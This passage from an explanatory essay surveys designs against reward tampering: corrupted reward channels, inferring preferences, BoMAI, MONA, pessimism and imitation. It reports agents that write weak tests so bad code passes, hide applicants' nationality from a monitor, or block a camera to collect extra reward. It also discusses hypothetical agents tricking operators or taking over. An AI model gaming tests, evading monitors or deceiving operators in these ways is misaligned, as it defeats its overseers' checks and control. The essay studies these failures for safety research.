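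The model may not represent the task at all. If no observation ever reveals whether the task is complete, training a model only to predict observations puts no pressure on it to track completion. MuZero's model learns to predict rewards, values and its own policy, so its training puts even less pressure on it to represent a box as distinct from the camera's picture of it.

An agent could combine belief-based rewards with the version of current-reward-function optimization that ignores changes to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions, this agent would have no incentive for either kind of tampering, but it would still need a reward function worth maximizing. They support the designs with arguments and small grid examples, and leave practical algorithms and tests to later work. Their analysis concerns the objective that designers give an agent, but a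 trained network might acquire a different one.

### Checking a reward from somewhere else

An agent could also treat each reward as a report that might be false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked when such an agent can learn the true reward. They extend the Markov decision process with a corruption function C. If the true reward in state s is R(s), the agent observes

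R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s)).

Their example is a cleaning robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces a reading of 1. Suppose it reads 0.2 when it cleans. Both readings may be correct, or the true rewards may be 0 in the shower and 0.8 for cleaning, with a fault that turns every reward x into 1 − x. The robot has the same evidence in both cases, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two cases add up to 1 per step, so it can't do well in both.

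Everitt and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that if every reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst agent. Restricting the corruption doesn't help enough by itself. Even if at most two states give false readings and the agent can move freely, it may settle permanently in a corrupt state. In their example with 100 possibly corrupt states, the worst-case regret is 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. This applies even to a Bayesian agent that aims at the true reward and tries to allow for false readings, because it has no evidence about which readings are false.

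The difficulty is that the robot learns about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower. With "decoupled" feedback, it can learn about one state while in another, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. Suppose there are only two places, the true rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one place gives false reports:

| Feedback | Reports in the kitchen | Reports in the shower | Possible true rewards (kitchen, shower) |
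| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Kitchen 0 | Shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

In the decoupled case, any other answer would require both places to give false reports.

The general theorem requires that the agent can reach every state and can get reports about each one, either from a state that the designers have made safe or from more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupt. If at most one state is corrupt, reports from three states are enough, because the majority must be right. An agent that learns from stories, or from careful evaluations back in the laboratory, can plausibly meet this condition. One that learns only from ordinary rewards can meet it only if no rewards are corrupt.

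The condition assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what the report is about. A sensor that fails in the shower fits this assumption, but an altered memory cell that the agent carries with it doesn't, because it could corrupt reports everywhere. Consistent corruption in every state looks the same as no corruption, so no number of reports can show that the condition holds, and the designers have to supply that knowledge.

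The theorem also leaves an agent that maximizes its readings with an incentive to tamper. Such an agent would go back to the shower even if everyone in the kitchen told it the reading was false.

For agents without decoupled feedback, Everitt and colleagues consider quantilization, which means choosing at random among states with a high reading instead of going to the highest. The agent's long-run regret is at most about 0.06 per step if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can stay in any state it chooses. The agent gives up some reward by not always choosing the best state. The method fails if most states with high readings are corrupt.

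### Inferring what people want

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent must satisfy a person's wishes as fully as it can, using the person's behavior as evidence of what they are. Everitt and colleagues analyze a general version of this design. They treat the person's wishes as fixed, so in their model the agent's actions cannot affect them. The evidence affects the reward only through the agent's later choices, so the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. In the diamond example, the agent goes straight to the user to find out what to collect.

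An agent that wants better information might cause harm to get it, for example by forcefully interrogating someone to learn their preferences. The design also needs a rule for how a person's wishes produce their behavior. The designers have to write this rule because the agent never observes the wishes directly and so can't learn it from data. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

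In a related design, the agent predicts which reward function people would have given it if it had followed a harmless policy, and maximizes that function. The agent can learn how people update the reward function, so the designers don't have to specify how people's wishes produce their behavior. However, the agent may ignore a correction that people make only because of something it actually did.

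Inference can also fail if the agent misperceives people. Everitt and colleagues' 2017 paper gives an example in which the agent always misreads a person's action in one state as a wish to remain there. No other state provides evidence about that wish, so the agent never leaves.

Even an agent that perceives accurately may confuse what people want with what they do to get it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which reason is hers will cook the wrong meals.

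The mistake can be much more serious. To use numbers that fit their main example, suppose finishing a task is worth 20, but first it takes an average of 100 steps worth 0 to get ready, then one unpleasant step worth −1. The whole cycle takes an average of 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. People willingly take the unpleasant step because of what follows, so the agent learns that this step is worth +1. By the agent's estimate, repeating the cycle earns 21/102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the unpleasant step earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and the person gets −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

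Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can make this mistake even with unlimited data. If people choose between single steps based on what they expect to follow, the method learns that expected value instead of the reward. Their results show that an agent with no incentive to tamper can still pursue something nobody wants. The results apply to a simple model of human choice and a three-state environment, and they leave a more general theorem to later work.

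### Short horizons

Controlling a camera is worthwhile only if the agent has enough steps left to benefit. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, an agent designed never to have enough steps left to do so. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room, exchanges text with a human operator, and maximizes only its reward for the present episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining steps bring a reward of 0, so BoMAI's rewards for that episode are fixed before its actions can affect the outside world.

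So no path leads from BoMAI's action through the outside world to the rewards it cares about. But Cohen and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee good behavior, because the agent acts on its own model of the world. BoMAI might believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, even after the operator has left. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process that later alters the memory. BoMAI's past rewards couldn't rule out this proximal model.

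The design therefore adds a strong inductive bias toward world models that use little memory. Each model has a limited amount of memory for calculating what happens during an episode, and each extra unit of it multiplies the model's prior weight by a number β below 1. A model that follows events outside the room during an episode should need more memory than one that follows only the room. With β = 0.5, 20 extra units reduce a model's prior weight to about a millionth of what it would otherwise be.

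BoMAI also plans with only its most probable model, so a less probable model gives it no reason to run a test. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that a sufficiently accurate model needs more memory than the true one if it isn't harmless. Their evidence for this assumption is indirect. Among better-performing programs on a public set of reinforcement learning tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment.

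This bias depends on the sealed room. An agent whose task involves the outside world has to model it anyway, so a penalty on memory would do much less to distinguish a model in which reward depends on the box from one in which it depends on the camera. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, so it doesn't rule out harmful models early on.

BoMAI gives up the ability to act directly in the world. Within the room, it eventually earns at least as much reward as the human mentor who chooses its actions whenever it explores. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better. But it has an incentive to make its answers convincing, whether or not they are correct. The researchers regard this as a fault people could fix by trial and error. BoMAI exists only in theory because it would have to consider far more models than any real computer could handle.

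Short horizons have been easier to try out in a less extreme form. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents to maximize only

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step.

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks promising to the overseer. It gains nothing by preparing a trick now that would raise its reward several steps later.

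Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both methods the same rewards:

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote tests so simple that bad code passed | Scored lower on its own tests, but its code did better on separate ones |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hinted at nationality through the tone of the summary | Made decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
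| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two | Pushed in one |

The writing and loan tasks used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and took two steps each. In the loan task, the researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. They then changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score didn't change. This is good evidence that the ordinary model was passing on nationality even though the monitor rarely flagged its summaries.

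The camera task is closest to Cohen's card, though it is a small grid world with no language model. The agent earns 1 for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step, and the game ends when the camera sees a block go in. Blocking the camera to get a second reward is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that looks only one step ahead gets no benefit from the second block when it pushes the first toward the camera. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, the agent began to block the camera. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without tampering.

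MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and based the approval on the outcome. The trained model again learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues left open how far approval can depend on outcomes before MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) takes up this question, reproducing the grid-world test and extending it to learned approval.

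The main drawback of MONA is that an agent trained with it is unlikely to learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such an agent could have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert players. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they consider those systems too limited for MONA's benefit to outweigh this drawback.

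MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A model can write code that recognizes the expected test cases and prints the right answers, or mislead the overseer about its current action. And MONA removes only the incentive that comes from its own training, so a model that had already learned to reason about its graders, as the late copy of o3 had, might continue to do so.

### Pessimism about untested actions

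An agent might plan far ahead and still leave the camera alone if it distrusts actions nobody has tried. A pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst result that any hypothesis it finds plausible predicts. In the earlier example, the box shows 0.6, 1,000 steps remain, and setting up the card takes one step without reward:

| Plan | Total if reward depends on the box | Total if reward depends on the camera | Worst case |
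| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on working | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Try the card, then act on the result | 599.4 | 999 | 599.4 |

An agent that maximizes expected reward tries the card even if it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 0.1, but a pessimistic agent doesn't try it even at 0.9 if it still finds the box hypothesis plausible. Pessimism therefore breaks the assumption that the agent acts on the value of information.

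But pessimism prevents useful experiments for the same reason. In the earlier example of the two levers, a pessimistic agent would never try the untested one, however many presses it had left. It could learn about new actions only if someone else took them, as BoMAI's mentor does.

The protection also lasts only while the box hypothesis remains plausible. An ordinary fault in the digit-reading program could refute that hypothesis even if the agent never touched the camera. Taking control of the camera could then be the better choice under the worst remaining hypothesis, unless the agent also considers it plausible that people would respond by switching it off.

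Dreamer 4 is penalized for moving away from human play, which is a mild form of this caution, but its results don't show whether pessimism would stop an agent from tampering.

### Imitation

An imitator doesn't choose actions to maximize a reward, so it doesn't need to infer what its reward depends on. Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had, so an imitator that did both would be imitating people very poorly.

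Cohen and Hutter consider the objection that some part of the imitator might acquire a goal of its own. To predict people well, a system may need a component that decides what to pay attention to. That component might work out that taking over the world first would let it predict more accurately. They reply that the component's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. A model in which those choices affect nothing else is simpler and fits everything the component has observed, so the component is unlikely to consider its effects on the outside world. Cohen gives a similar explanation for why chess programs don't investigate their reward.

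They answer Christiano's argument about simulators in much the same way. Suppose beings in another universe pick an important world at random and broadcast data from it. A hypothesis that describes this must specify which world they picked and where in it the data come from. A hypothesis that specifies the world directly needs the same details but doesn't have to describe the beings, so it should be simpler. Both replies depend on how strongly a trained network favors simple explanations, which can't be settled by argument alone.

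Imitation limits an agent roughly to what people can already do, although a program might do it faster or more often. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent trained with MONA can exceed this limit, because an overseer can recognize a good action without being able to think of it.

Researchers have trained many imitators, but none capable enough to test the claim about extinction. Those described earlier learned the wrong cue, for example by braking only when the dashboard light is on, and such an imitator may stop resembling a person in unfamiliar situations. The argument also no longer applies directly once developers train an imitator further with rewards, as they usually do with language models.
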